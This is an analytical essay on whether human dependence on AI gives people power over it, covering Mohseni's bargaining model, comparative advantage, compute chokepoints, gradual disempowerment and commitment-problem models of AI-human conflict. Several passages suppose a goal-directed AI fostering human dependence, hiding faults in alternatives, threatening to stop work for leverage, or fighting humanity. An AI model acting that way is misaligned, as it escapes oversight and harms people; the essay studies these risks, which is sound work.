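Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that a number of Anthropic employees expect people to hand authority to superintelligent AI, and think that in many cases they should. The usual example is that people should drive much less once self-driving cars are clearly safer than human drivers. By the same reasoning, it would be irrational or even unethical to refuse AI control if it can prevent disasters better than anyone else.

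Mills collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that seemed to support this. In February 2026 Amodei said that society would want to turn over "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. He had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

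Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported for Newsweek that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes, and that greater efficiency would not justify rule by AI, just as it does not justify autocracy. He thought Axios had confused AI governing society with AI completing a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of talking about human control without changing what they build. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, Suleyman of Microsoft agreed. Axios stood by its story.

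Amodei's distinction is clear for a car but much less clear for a finance ministry. Suppose AI forecasts tax revenue, drafts the budget and answers questions about it, and ministers approve the result. Each of these is a task, and the ministers still formally govern. But if nobody in the ministry could produce or check a budget without AI, the ministers could hardly reject the AI's draft. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science.

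The argument from driving compares how well people and AI make each decision today, but leaves out what people would lose if they could never go back to making those decisions themselves. Considering that loss does not settle every case. If AI drivers prevented most road deaths, having people drive just to stay in practice would kill some of them. Keeping a few people in practice at managing budgets or power grids would do much less harm, and losing the ability to do these jobs would be much worse than losing the ability to drive.

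### From servant to master

Samuel Butler expanded his 1863 letter about machines into three chapters of *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country that has banned them. The chapters reproduce an imaginary treatise, which warns that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". It argues that machines serve people only if people fuel, mend and improve them, and that anyone who stops doing so suffers for it. Without machines, or the knowledge to make new ones, people would be extinct in six weeks, according to the treatise. It adds that competition keeps people improving machines, because whoever neglects the best ones falls behind. The treatise persuades the Erewhonians to destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years, and the civil war over this kills about half of them.

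People can depend on something without being ruled by it. A modern city would run short of clean water and food within days of losing electricity, but people still decide what to use electricity for, and they maintain the grid because they want light and heat. Butler's treatise treats having to look after something as though it were the same as having to obey it. Dependence on electricity does give leverage to whoever can cut the supply, which is one reason governments regulate electricity companies. Dependence on AI that only did what it was told would similarly benefit the people who controlled it, and a government among them might come to need its citizens less.

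An AI that pursues goals of its own would differ from a power grid, which does not react when a town buys generators to manage without it. An AI whose goals would suffer if people stopped using it would have a reason to cut its prices, hide faults in whatever they planned to use instead, or threaten to stop work, whether or not it was conscious or bore anyone ill will. It would also have a reason to make people more dependent in the first place, because its threat to stop work would give it more leverage as they lost skills.

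In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* (2026), the biophysicist Gregory Stock imagines an extreme case of dependence, in which a superintelligence spends a century making itself useful in everything from farming to friendship and then switches itself off. In his scenario, 95% of people die within months because they have forgotten how to live without it, and the machines later restart in an undamaged world. Stock does not expect this to happen. It would require AI to be self-sufficient and nearly every AI system to stop at once. If several developers' systems had different goals, those that kept working would take over the customers of those that stopped. People could also keep seeds, manuals and generators, and stay practiced enough to use them.

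Much therefore depends on the AI's goals. A system that cared about people would have no reason to want them helpless, and it might insist that surgeons occasionally operate without it to maintain their skills.

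## Does being needed give people power over AI?

People have leverage over an AI that needs them, but it may not be enough to keep them as well off as they were before AI. An AI that doesn't care about people won't give them more than their cooperation is worth to it, and if it bargains well it may give them much less.

### Power as the other side's dependence

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) argued that power belongs to a relationship rather than to a person, since someone can dominate one acquaintance and obey another. His central principle is that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B depends more on A the more B wants what A can provide and the harder it is to get elsewhere. For example, a builder depends heavily on a bank if she badly needs a loan and no other bank will give her one.

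Two sides can have power over each other at the same time. If people and an AI would each lose 90% of what they have by separating, each could hurt the other badly, whereas if each would lose 10%, they could part without much trouble. Neither side has an advantage in either case, so the power advantage alone can't distinguish the two. Emerson therefore measured the cohesion of a relationship by the average of the two dependencies, and the power advantage by the difference between them. As AI comes to need people less and people come to need AI more, the advantage moves to the AI, even if cohesion stays the same.

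Emerson thought unequal relationships were unstable because the stronger side is tempted to use its power, which gives the weaker side a reason to change the relationship. The weaker side can learn to want less, find alternatives, make itself more valued, or cut off the stronger side's alternatives. It can also change its values so that giving in hurts less. For example, a town that disliked surveillance might come to accept it because the AI running its hospital insisted on it. The town would then suffer less, but it would still be no more able to refuse the AI's next demand.

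Economists and political scientists have applied the same idea to countries. Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that ordinary trade between a large country and a small one gives the large one power, even if nobody planned it. Keohane (2025), in *Joseph S. Nye Jr*, recalls that he and Nye built on Hirschman in *Power and Interdependence* (1977), where they argued that the state that depends less on a relationship can use this as political leverage. *When global trade is about more than money* (Harvard Gazette, 2025) reports that the economists Ernest Liu and David Yang tested Hirschman's predictions with trade data. They found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest.

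Using this kind of power can weaken it. Keohane thinks that American trade threats have driven China to reduce its need for American markets and technology, because self-reliance is worth large sacrifices when a partner is unreliable. People who threatened to withhold their work from an AI would likewise give it, or the company running it, a reason to replace them sooner.

*Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988) uses bargaining theory to raise a more basic objection. Suppose trade between two countries is worth 100 units a year, and the larger country, which needs it less, has already bargained for 80 of them. If it now wants a naval base, it can't get one just by threatening to stop trading, because the 80 units were already the most that this threat could win. It has to buy the base by accepting less than 80. Hirschman himself came to doubt, in *Beyond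 asymmetry* (1978), that trade gives as much influence as his earlier book had implied.

The objection matters for people who want more from AI than income. If they have already used the AI's need for them to get the largest share of resources it will accept, they have no bargaining power left to secure the right to inspect or correct it. They would have to take a smaller share to get that right.

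### Mohseni's bargaining model

Mohseni uses a mathematical model to work out how much protection being needed can give. The two parties are the human population and the population of AI systems. The model applies even if they never actually negotiate, as long as they could want different things, each can affect how well the other does, and what each gets depends on what would happen if they stopped cooperating.

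There is one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. People get a share x and the AI gets the rest.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | People's share of the resources |
| s | How productive resources are in human hands (1 before AI, more with it) |
| κ | The AI's capability, meaning its output per unit of resources |
| θ | The AI's independence, from 0 to 1 |
| x̄ | The *working share*, which people must get to keep their labour and institutions going |
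| x_h | The *baseline share*, which makes people as well off as they were before AI |
| α | The AI's alignment, from 0 to 1 |
| p | The AI's bargaining power, from 0 to 1 |
| δ | The fraction of their pre-AI payoff that people lose if cooperation breaks down |

The human payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources people hold and s is how productive those resources are in human hands. As x grows, the payoff rises quickly at first and then levels off. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so their baseline is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI raises s. If s rises to 3, people reach the baseline with only a third of the resources. The second third adds 0.23 and the last third adds 0.09. In general, people need a share of 1/s to reach the baseline.

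The AI's output is κ(1 − x) if people get at least the working share. If they get less, they stop contributing and its output falls to θκ(1 − x). The AI's payoff is (1 − α) times its own output plus α times the human payoff. An AI with α = 0 gives people resources only in return for what they contribute, and Mohseni's first two results concern such an AI.

If cooperation breaks down, the AI has all the resources but only the fraction θ of its normal productivity, so it produces θκ. People are left with 1 − δ times their baseline. Each side's gain from cooperating is the amount it receives above this fallback. The two sides settle on the division that maximises the human gain raised to the power 1 − p, multiplied by the AI's gain raised to the power p. At p = 0.5 this is the standard solution that John Nash proposed in 1950, and a higher p moves the division in the AI's favour.

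### When can trade benefit both sides?

The first result takes only a few steps to derive. With people's cooperation the AI gets κ(1 − x), and without it the AI gets κθ. It gains from a deal only if 1 − x is greater than θ, so people's share has to be less than 1 − θ. Their share must also be at least the working share, because the AI would otherwise be giving away resources for nothing. And it must be more than the baseline share, or people would be no better off than before AI. A share that meets all three conditions exists only if

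θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

Suppose s is 3 and the working share is 0.05. People then need more than one third of the resources, so trade can benefit both sides only while the AI's independence is below 2/3. At an independence of 0.5, any share between one third and one half benefits both sides. At 0.7, the AI will give up less than 0.3 of the resources, which is less than people need. If s is 10, people need only a tenth of the resources, and the limit on independence rises to 0.9.

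Exchange mutualism can therefore survive a lot of automation, provided that AI also makes people's resources go much further. At an independence of 0.99, people would have to live as well as they did before AI on less than a hundredth of the resources, and in the economy where they supply only 0.1% of output, on less than a thousandth. Mohseni doubts that technology can shrink people's needs without limit, since they require some land, food and energy. The working share can also set the stricter limit. If s were 100 but keeping people at work still took 5% of the resources, trade would fail at an independence of 0.95 rather than 0.99. At full independence trade fails however little people need, because anything they receive is a pure loss to an AI that doesn't care about them.

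The AI's capability κ does not appear in the condition because its two effects cancel in this model. On Emerson's principle, a more capable AI might be easier to pressure because it has more output to lose, or harder to pressure because it can do more alone. Suppose independence is 0.5 and people ask for 40% of the resources. If κ is 1, the AI gets 0.6 by agreeing and 0.5 by refusing. If κ is 1,000, it gets 600 by agreeing and 500 by refusing. Agreeing leaves it 20% better off in both cases.

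A very powerful AI that still relied on people for half its output would thus have as much reason to trade with them as a weak AI that relied on them equally. Capability matters indirectly, because a more capable AI will probably learn to do without people, though Mohseni assumes this rather than deriving it. He recommends monitoring how much of AI's labour, chips and power still requires people, as well as what AI can do.

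### When the AI is the better bargainer

Mohseni's second result is that people may not get a good deal even when the first condition shows that one is possible. As the AI's bargaining power approaches 1, the human payoff falls to the higher of what people would have after a breakdown and what the working share gives them. Both can be well below the baseline, even if the AI could produce nothing without people.

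When s is 3 and the working share is 0.05, that share gives people a payoff of about 0.14, less than a quarter of their baseline. If they would lose half their baseline in a breakdown, they can insist on at least 0.32, but a perfect bargainer would give them no more than that.

Less extreme bargaining power can also leave people worse off, even if the AI depends on them fully. With the same numbers and full dependence, the formula gives people about 71% of the resources if the AI's bargaining power is 0.15. If it is 0.85, they get about 24% and end up roughly a fifth below their baseline.

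A more capable AI may not be a better bargainer, though Mohseni assumes it would be. Patience is an important part of bargaining power, and *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* points out that the side that needs a deal less may still be more impatient. An AI that works a hundred times faster than people loses a lot of work in a week's stoppage, and if it is racing a rival, it may also lose its lead. But people would also be under pressure to settle during a long stoppage, because they have to eat. A fast AI could also prepare its position and commit to it before people had agreed on theirs.

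Mohseni illustrates both results with a path from AI that needs people to AI that doesn't. Position on the path, t, runs from 0 to 1 and isn't a date. As t rises, capability goes from 1 to 1,000, independence from 0.1 to 1, bargaining power from 0.15 to 1, and the loss people would suffer in a breakdown from 20% to 95% of their baseline. Exchange mutualism ends at t = 0.27, where the AI's independence is only 0.34 and it would still lose about two thirds of its output without people. A deal that benefits both sides remains possible until t = 0.63, where independence passes 2/3, but people no longer have the bargaining power to get one.

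The gap between 0.27 and 0.63 depends heavily on how bargaining power changes, and Mohseni chose a path on which bargaining power rises fastest at the start. His formula gives later endings for two other paths, with everything else unchanged.

| The AI's bargaining power | Trade stops keeping people above baseline at t = | AI's independence at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Rises fastest at first (Mohseni's path) | 0.27 | 0.34 |
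| Rises steadily from 0.15 to 1 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Stays at 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Limit for any bargain | 0.63 | 0.67 |

So the claim that trade fails long before AI can manage alone depends on the guess that AI will quickly become a much better bargainer. Even if it doesn't, trade eventually fails as long as AI's independence keeps rising while s stays the same.

Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters, with s ranging from 1.5 to 100 and capability from 1 to 10,000. A deal that would benefit both sides was possible in 62.3% of these combinations, but bargaining produced one in only 36.8%. An exchange mutualism occurred in 99.6% of the combinations where independence, bargaining power and the human cost of a breakdown were all low, compared with 4.1% where all three were high.

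These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew independence evenly from 0 to 1, and drawing it only from 0.9 upwards would have produced far fewer deals. Still, the sweep shows that bargaining power is important, since it prevented about two in five of the possible deals.

### Comparative advantage

*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) gives an economist's reason to expect that people will always have something to sell. In its example, an AI using a fixed amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. The AI is five times as productive as the human at medicine, but using it as a doctor means giving up $2,000 of engineering work an hour, so it makes sense to leave the medical work to the human.

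This is comparative advantage, which depends on what each worker would otherwise be doing, not on who is better at the job. Smith argues that it persists even if AI becomes cheaper or more plentiful, as long as computing power is finite. A richer society would find more valuable things to do with AI, so diverting it to medicine would mean giving up more and more value elsewhere.

If this doctor and this AI were the whole economy, they would produce $2,200 an hour together and the AI would produce $2,000 alone. The AI's independence would be 0.91, so it would give up at most 9% of the total to keep the doctor working. If people needed a tenth of the resources to match their lives before AI, 9% would be slightly too little. Mohseni finds this gap in the argument. People need to add more than it takes to keep them at their baseline, and comparative advantage shows only that they add something.

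Smith has a good answer to this, though. The doctor could produce her $200 whether or not the AI existed. She doesn't run on chips, so an AI that used all the world's chips would take nothing from her. In Mohseni's model, by contrast, the AI could use all the resources that people have. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether people and AI will compete for the same things.

Smith concedes that AI might compete with people for energy, which both need. If more energy could always be turned into more computing power, the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford fuel or food. Horses lost out to motor vehicles in a similar way. They could still pull things, but the land and labour needed to keep them had become more valuable in other uses. Smith thinks people can avoid the same fate, partly because energy is not the main obstacle to making more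 computing power. The cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years, while energy prices have changed little.

He also expects governments to step in before people starve. When he republished the essay in 2026, he added that the economic danger was AI taking too much land and energy, and that his argument could be read as a case for legal limits on data centres. That seems right, but then the limits protect people, and comparative advantage implies only that they will find work once the limits exist. His argument also assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits, whereas Mohseni's AI keeps its output for its own goals. He lists an AI that owns its means of production among his worries.

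Even with enough energy for everyone, the theory of comparative advantage doesn't predict how well a job will pay. *On comparative advantage and AGI* returns to the example of horses, which people still keep for fun but in far smaller numbers than before the car. No economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level. *Why I'm worried about job loss* argues that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks at a fraction of today's wages. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a direct reply to Smith, objects that the theory relies on simplifying assumptions that fail when AI is strong enough. One of these may be a fixed supply of workers. Textbook examples of trade usually take each country's workforce as given, but a company can add AI workers by buying more chips.

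People would be in a better position if they kept an ability that AI needed and lacked. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents a model in which a person can earn more than an AI that far exceeds people in every other domain, if people are better at coordinating work and this advantage is valuable enough. As AI becomes more competent in the path the paper plots, human coordinators move into teams of AI workers and keep their jobs, but their wages fall. People whose strength is production rather than coordination drop out of employment.

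*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes checking as another such role. Unverified AI work can create legal and financial liabilities, so people remain valuable for giving final approval. The paper argues that this advantage is precarious because AI is getting better at measuring and simulating the things people now have to judge. In Mohseni's terms, coordination and checking could limit AI's independence for a while, and each would matter as much as the output AI would lose without it.

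### Competition between AIs

People may also hope to gain power by making AI systems compete for them. Mohseni models this as an auction in which several AIs bid for the human population as a partner and only one can win. The winner produces at full productivity, and the others produce at the fraction θ of that. Each AI is willing to raise its offer until winning is worth no more than losing, which happens when people's share reaches 1 − θ.

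At an independence of 0.5, competition would give people half the resources, more than the third they need when s is 3. This would hold even if each AI bargained far better than people did, because the rival's offer would determine their share. Such competition could secure nearly all the deals in Mohseni's sweep that were possible but not reached.

Competition between AIs can't give people much power if the AIs barely need them. At an independence of 0.9, the bidding stops at a tenth of the resources. At 1 nobody bids, because an AI has no reason to outbid its rivals for something that none of them needs.

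Competition may also be weaker than in the auction because, as Mohseni notes, copies of one model, or several models run by one developer, may bargain as a single party. Rival AIs would also bid up the price of land and electricity, which would leave people who have to buy them worse off if no deal is reached, and people who own them better off.

### Which assumptions carry the results?

Mohseni's most important modelling choice is what the AI has if cooperation breaks down. He assumes that it holds all the resources, whereas today people and their companies own every data centre. This assumption is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the model, because people keep part of their old payoff after a breakdown unless δ is 1, and they would need some resources for that.

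Suppose people could keep a fifth of the resources if the arrangement broke down. The AI would then produce 0.8 × θκ without them. When s is 3, it would accept a deal that restored their baseline up to an independence of 0.83, instead of 0.67. Mohseni would count their hold on those resources as a loss they can impose on the AI, not as a gain from trade, but it would make a large difference to them either way. The first result is best read as describing what being needed can do, by itself, for people who have no other way to keep resources from the AI.

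The second result depends more on the working share. In the model, people contribute nothing below this share and everything above it, so the AI gains nothing by paying them more than that. Real employers often pay above the minimum because better-paid workers stay longer and take more care. An AI that needed skilled and willing people might do the same, however well it bargained. People whose work is hard to supervise would benefit much more than people whose every movement an AI can direct through an earpiece.

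The exact bargaining formula matters less. Mohseni tried two alternatives to Nash's solution on 512 combinations of parameters, leaving out bargaining power. Exchange mutualism held in 36% of combinations under Nash's solution and in 39% under a formula that gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. It held in 59% under a formula that equalises the gains themselves, but he puts little weight on that figure because it changes with the units used to measure each side's payoff. The first result holds for any bargaining formula, since it concerns which deals exist.

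Finally, the model treats humanity as one party that can withhold all its cooperation at once, but the tens of millions of people whose work AI depends on live in rival countries and work for rival companies. If an AI can get the same work from any of several groups, those groups may undercut one another until the AI's need for their work earns them nothing.

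## Which people would hold that power?

An AI can depend heavily on human work without most people having any power over it. People have leverage only if they control something the AI can't get elsewhere, and most people don't. Even if the AI would stop working without miners, a single miner has little to bargain with if a thousand others can run the same machine.

### Suppliers who undercut one another

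Mohseni proves this for identical groups that can each supply what an AI needs. Each group states the least it will accept, and an AI that doesn't care about people buys from the group that asks for the least.

Suppose three towns could each run the mine that an AI depends on. Each town had 100 units of income before AI, and would have 60 if the AI bought from one of the others. If the first town asks for 90, the second can win the contract by asking for 85, and the third by asking for 80. The bidding stops at 60, because a town would have that much without working for the AI. The winning town therefore gets no more than the losers, and all three are 40% poorer than they were before AI.

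How much the AI needs the mine makes no difference. It might lose nearly all its output if every town refused, but a town that refuses alone loses the contract to a neighbour. Towns with unequal disagreement points do little better. If those points are 40, 60 and 70, the town with 40 wins but gets at most 60, because the town with 60 would undercut anything higher.

The towns would be much stronger if the AI needed all three of them, since each could hold out for more. If it needed only two, the third would still undercut the others. Bargaining power depends on how many spare suppliers there are. AI probably needs only about 1% of the world's workers today, which leaves an enormous reserve of replacements for any job that most people could learn quickly. An engineer who can repair a chip-printing machine has more bargaining power, at least while training a replacement takes years.

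The towns could also agree to ask for 95. Nobody can undercut a coalition that controls the whole supply, but each town would be tempted to leave it and win the contract at 94. Mohseni's model has only one round of bidding, but suppliers who deal with each other for years can punish a town that leaves the agreement. Three towns might well keep to it for that reason, though tens of millions of workers in rival countries would find it much harder.

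### An elite and everyone else

Mohseni also computed an example in which 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on, such as computing and its supply chain. The AI, this elite and everyone else bargain over the resources. The bottom rows of the table give the lowest alignment at which each group ends up above its pre-AI baseline.

| | Elite | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 5% | 95% |
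| Bargaining power (the AI has 0.5) | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Loss if cooperation breaks down | 20% | 80% |
| Alignment needed at independence 0.5 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Alignment needed at independence 0.9 | 0 | 0.96 |

The elite needs no care from the AI until independence passes 0.92. At an independence of 0.5, people on average need an alignment of 0.73, so an AI with an alignment of 0.75 would make people better off on average but leave 95% of them worse off. The exact figures depend on the units Mohseni chose for the payoffs, so the comparison between the groups is more informative than any one number.

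The gap at an independence of 0.5 arises because he assumed that everyone else bargains less well than the elite and loses more in a breakdown. When he gave everyone else the elite's values for both, they needed no alignment either. The supplier result is a good reason to expect weaker bargaining, since most workers can replace one another. He simply picked the losses of 20% and 80%. An elite with its own land and power stations might well lose less than people who depend on wages, but nobody has measured how much less.

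At higher independence, the size of the groups matters too. In this example, each person needs a tenth of their pre-AI resources to be as well off as before, so 95% of the population needs 9.5% of all resources. At an independence of 0.9, an AI that didn't care would give up at most 10%, and the elite's share would also have to come out of that 10%.

The example gives the majority more power than they might have in reality, because a three-way bargain of this sort needs everyone's consent, so even people who supply nothing can block it. A real elite could make a deal with the AI and leave the majority out.

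### Who controls the chips?

Proposals to govern AI through computing rely on a chokepoint of this kind. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms, because large data centres are hard to hide, a regulator can count chips or deny them to someone, and very few companies can make the best ones. The industry is still concentrated in 2026. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the most advanced chips, Nvidia designs most of those used for AI, and a handful of American companies run many of the largest data centres.

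These companies and the governments that regulate them have leverage that a miner lacks, though some of it works slowly. If ASML stopped selling machines, chip factories would struggle to expand, but existing chips would keep running for years. A company that cut the power to a data centre would stop the AI running there at once, but only if the AI couldn't move its work to another data centre.

Mohseni points out that this kind of control protects the public only if whoever has it treats the public well. Spreading the chips among many owners doesn't solve the problem, because competing owners would undercut each other just as the towns did, and nobody would have much leverage over the AI. Concentrating the chips among a few owners would preserve the leverage, but only those owners would have it. Sastry and colleagues warned that controlling computing could centralise power. The public would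 do best if it jointly controlled the chokepoint through a government it could vote out.

### If AI remains a tool

If AI stays subordinate, as Yann LeCun expects, it won't take resources for its own purposes, but some people will still control it. Mohseni says his model then applies to those people. Alignment now means how much they care about everyone else, and independence means how much they could produce without everyone else's help.

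Suppose a company's owners command AI systems that could run 95% of its operations without other people. If the owners cared only about output, they would give up at most 5% of their resources to keep everyone else cooperating. Perfectly obedient AI wouldn't help the public, because it would divide the resources however the owners wanted.

There are still reasons to prefer human owners to an indifferent AI. Most people care about somebody besides themselves, and an owner has relatives, neighbours and a reputation. A court can also send an owner to prison. But a ruler who wants to ignore the courts has always needed soldiers and officials to help, and some of them refuse. AI that does exactly what it is told would never refuse, so it could remove one of the oldest limits on the people in charge.

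### When institutions need people less

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this worry from individual rulers to whole institutions. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people's interests partly because they relied on people. Companies needed workers and customers. Songs and beliefs spread only if people liked them enough to repeat them. Governments needed taxpayers, soldiers and civil servants, who could cause problems by refusing to cooperate.

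As AI takes over these roles, the institutions could gradually become less responsive to what people want, even if no AI tries to seize power. Losing influence in one area would also make people more likely to lose it in others. For example, people who have lost their wages have less money to fund a political campaign or a newspaper, and governments with fewer critics can more easily write rules that favour automated companies.

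Pensioners show that people can do well without being economically useful while other people run the state. They do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. People's votes still count legally if their jobs disappear, but an election removes a government only if officials, police and soldiers accept the result. At present, people with parents and pensions of their own do those jobs, so we can't infer from this example whether people would do as well if machines ran the state.

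Drago and Laine (2025) argue similarly in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies look after people who bring them money or can threaten their power. Silicon Valley companies, for example, have given programmers free meals and even done their laundry, because programmers were scarce and could leave. A government funded by income tax likewise gains from good schools, since educated citizens earn more. If its revenue comes from a few AI companies instead, it loses that reason to pay for schools.

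### The evidence from oil

Drago and Laine compare this future to states that depend on oil or minerals, whose governments can get rich without a productive population. The political scientist Michael Ross tested part of the idea in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He found that states with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. One of his explanations was that governments that collect little tax from their citizens face less pressure to answer to them.

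Political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. They followed countries over much longer periods and reported that relying more on oil did not generally make a country less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that oil began to hold back democracy only around the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies. If they are right, the harm came from rulers gaining control of the money, which fits the worry about who controls AI.

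Oil states with similar incomes have also treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned a little over $8,000 a person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both countries had autocrats who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109, and most of the population remained extremely poor.

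Eibl and Hertog think autocrats share oil money when they fear revolt, as in Oman, where the sultan came to power during a rebellion. Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would restrain a government with advanced AI, which could spot nearly every threat early and put down an uprising with drones. They add that a ruler who made concessions out of fear could withdraw them once the danger passed.

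Norway is the best case for optimism. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each citizen. Norway was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that countries that were already fairly democratic escaped the political harm that oil did elsewhere. This finding is encouraging for countries that have strong institutions when advanced AI arrives.

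But Norway gets only about 30% of its government revenue from oil, so it still relies on taxing people and ordinary businesses. Nobody has seen how a democracy behaves when it needs almost nothing from its citizens. Drago and Laine suggest watching for governments that come to depend on revenue from AI companies the way oil states depend on oil. That would be a useful warning, but it wouldn't be enough to predict what happens next. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, one of the poorest countries in the world, gets about a third of its revenue from mining, close to Norway's share from oil.

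The comparison with oil may also understate the problem. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to invest in other industries and the people who work in them. Oil revenue also replaces only taxes, while AI could replace a government's soldiers and officials too.

### Does competition force states to neglect people?

A government that wanted to look after its citizens might fear falling behind one that didn't. The political scientist Morgan MacInnes and colleagues argue in *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024) that rivalry between states limits which kinds of society can survive. A new technology can therefore make people worse off even though it lets them do more.

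Suppose a generous state has a strength of 10 and a harsh one has 8. A new technology raises the generous state to 12 and the harsh one to 15. The generous state is richer than before, but it may now have to copy its rival or risk defeat. Drago and Laine retell one of the paper's historical examples, in which technology first hurt ordinary people and later helped them. Bronze was scarce, so bronze weapons gave power to a small elite of chariot warriors. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of foot soldiers, and inequality fell.

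MacInnes presented this work at a workshop in July 2025. One listener, Schaeffer, wrote down its steps in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (2025) and couldn't decide whether they were platitudes or clearly wrong. Institutions almost certainly affect both welfare and strength. The main uncertainty is how strongly competition selects among them. Conquest has destroyed very few states since 1945, which suggests that a country can survive well short of maximum strength. But governments also copy successful rivals without being invaded, and *Technological Change and the International System* (2021) argues that competition makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of new technology.

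Liam Patell of GovAI, a research organisation, answered MacInnes directly at the same workshop. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, he used evolutionary game theory to argue that states can settle into an arrangement that preserves welfare under certain conditions, such as when only two of them compete. Two rivals can watch each other closely and hold back as long as the other does, but among twenty it is more likely that one will stop doing so.

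The race to build advanced AI may be close to a two-way contest. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models it as a game between the United States and China. But companies inside each country also compete, and two suspicious governments may not find a good arrangement even though one is possible.

Even a lasting truce might not stop rulers from squeezing their populations. *War Interaction Capacity and the Structures of State Systems* argues that leaders try to get as many resources as they can, regardless of how much outside competition they face. A ruler with no foreign rivals would need less from the population for military strength, but could still want the money.

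## Can an agreement last while AI grows stronger?

An agreement that suits people and AI today can fail simply because both expect AI to be much stronger later. The AI, or the company that runs it, may promise to keep the present terms, but people have little reason to trust the promise if nobody will be able to enforce it. They may prefer to stop AI's development while they still can, even though both sides would do better if the promise were kept. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, an idea they developed to explain wars.

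### Why a rising power can't promise today's terms

War destroys things that two states could have shared, so some settlement is normally better for both than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach one. They may disagree about who would win, because each has reasons to hide or exaggerate its strength. But even states that know everything about each other may fight if one of them would later have a reason to break the settlement.

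In an invented example, people and an AI divide 100 units of income now and another 100 later. A conflict would destroy a fifth of that income, now and later, and the winner would take the rest. People would have a 90% chance of winning a conflict now but only a 10% chance later.

Suppose people and an AI have 100 units to divide in each of two rounds. If people start a conflict in the first round, 160 of the 200 units remain, and people can expect 90% of those, or 144. Both sides would do better if people got 75 units in each round and the AI got 25. But in the second round, the AI could expect 72 units from a conflict, so it won't accept less. It therefore can't credibly promise people more than 28 units in that round. Even if it gave them all 100 units in the first round, they would get only 128 in total, which is less than the 144 they can expect from starting a conflict now.

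| | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict now | 144 | 16 |
| 75 and 25 in each round, if both could rely on it | 150 | 50 |
| The most the AI can credibly offer people | 128 | 72 |

So people start the conflict, and both sides lose. The AI loses more, since it gets 16 units instead of 50, and it would benefit greatly from being able to make a binding commitment.

Nobody in this example is malicious or mistaken. Fearon points out that the declining side acts "because it fears the peace it will have to accept", even if it doesn't expect to be attacked later. In 1914, for example, German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but once it was stronger, Austria would have had to give way, which would have tempted Russia to push further. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but not that it caused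 the First World War by itself.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that whether bargaining fails depends on how much power shifts and how fast. In the example, people's later chance of winning is 10%, and an agreement would become possible if it were above 30%. Powell also derived a condition for patient sides that bargain indefinitely. If a conflict would destroy a fifth of everything, bargaining fails when one side's chance of winning drops by more than 25 percentage points from one round to the next. A drop of 80 points could therefore pass peacefully if it were spread evenly over four rounds, but not if it happened in one.

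### Goldstein's case that AI and humanity might fight

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this theory to AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, reason strategically and are about as powerful as humanity. He thinks the usual causes of war are especially likely to be present between such systems and humanity. He leaves out far stronger AI because it would lose so little in a conflict that it would have no reason to bargain.

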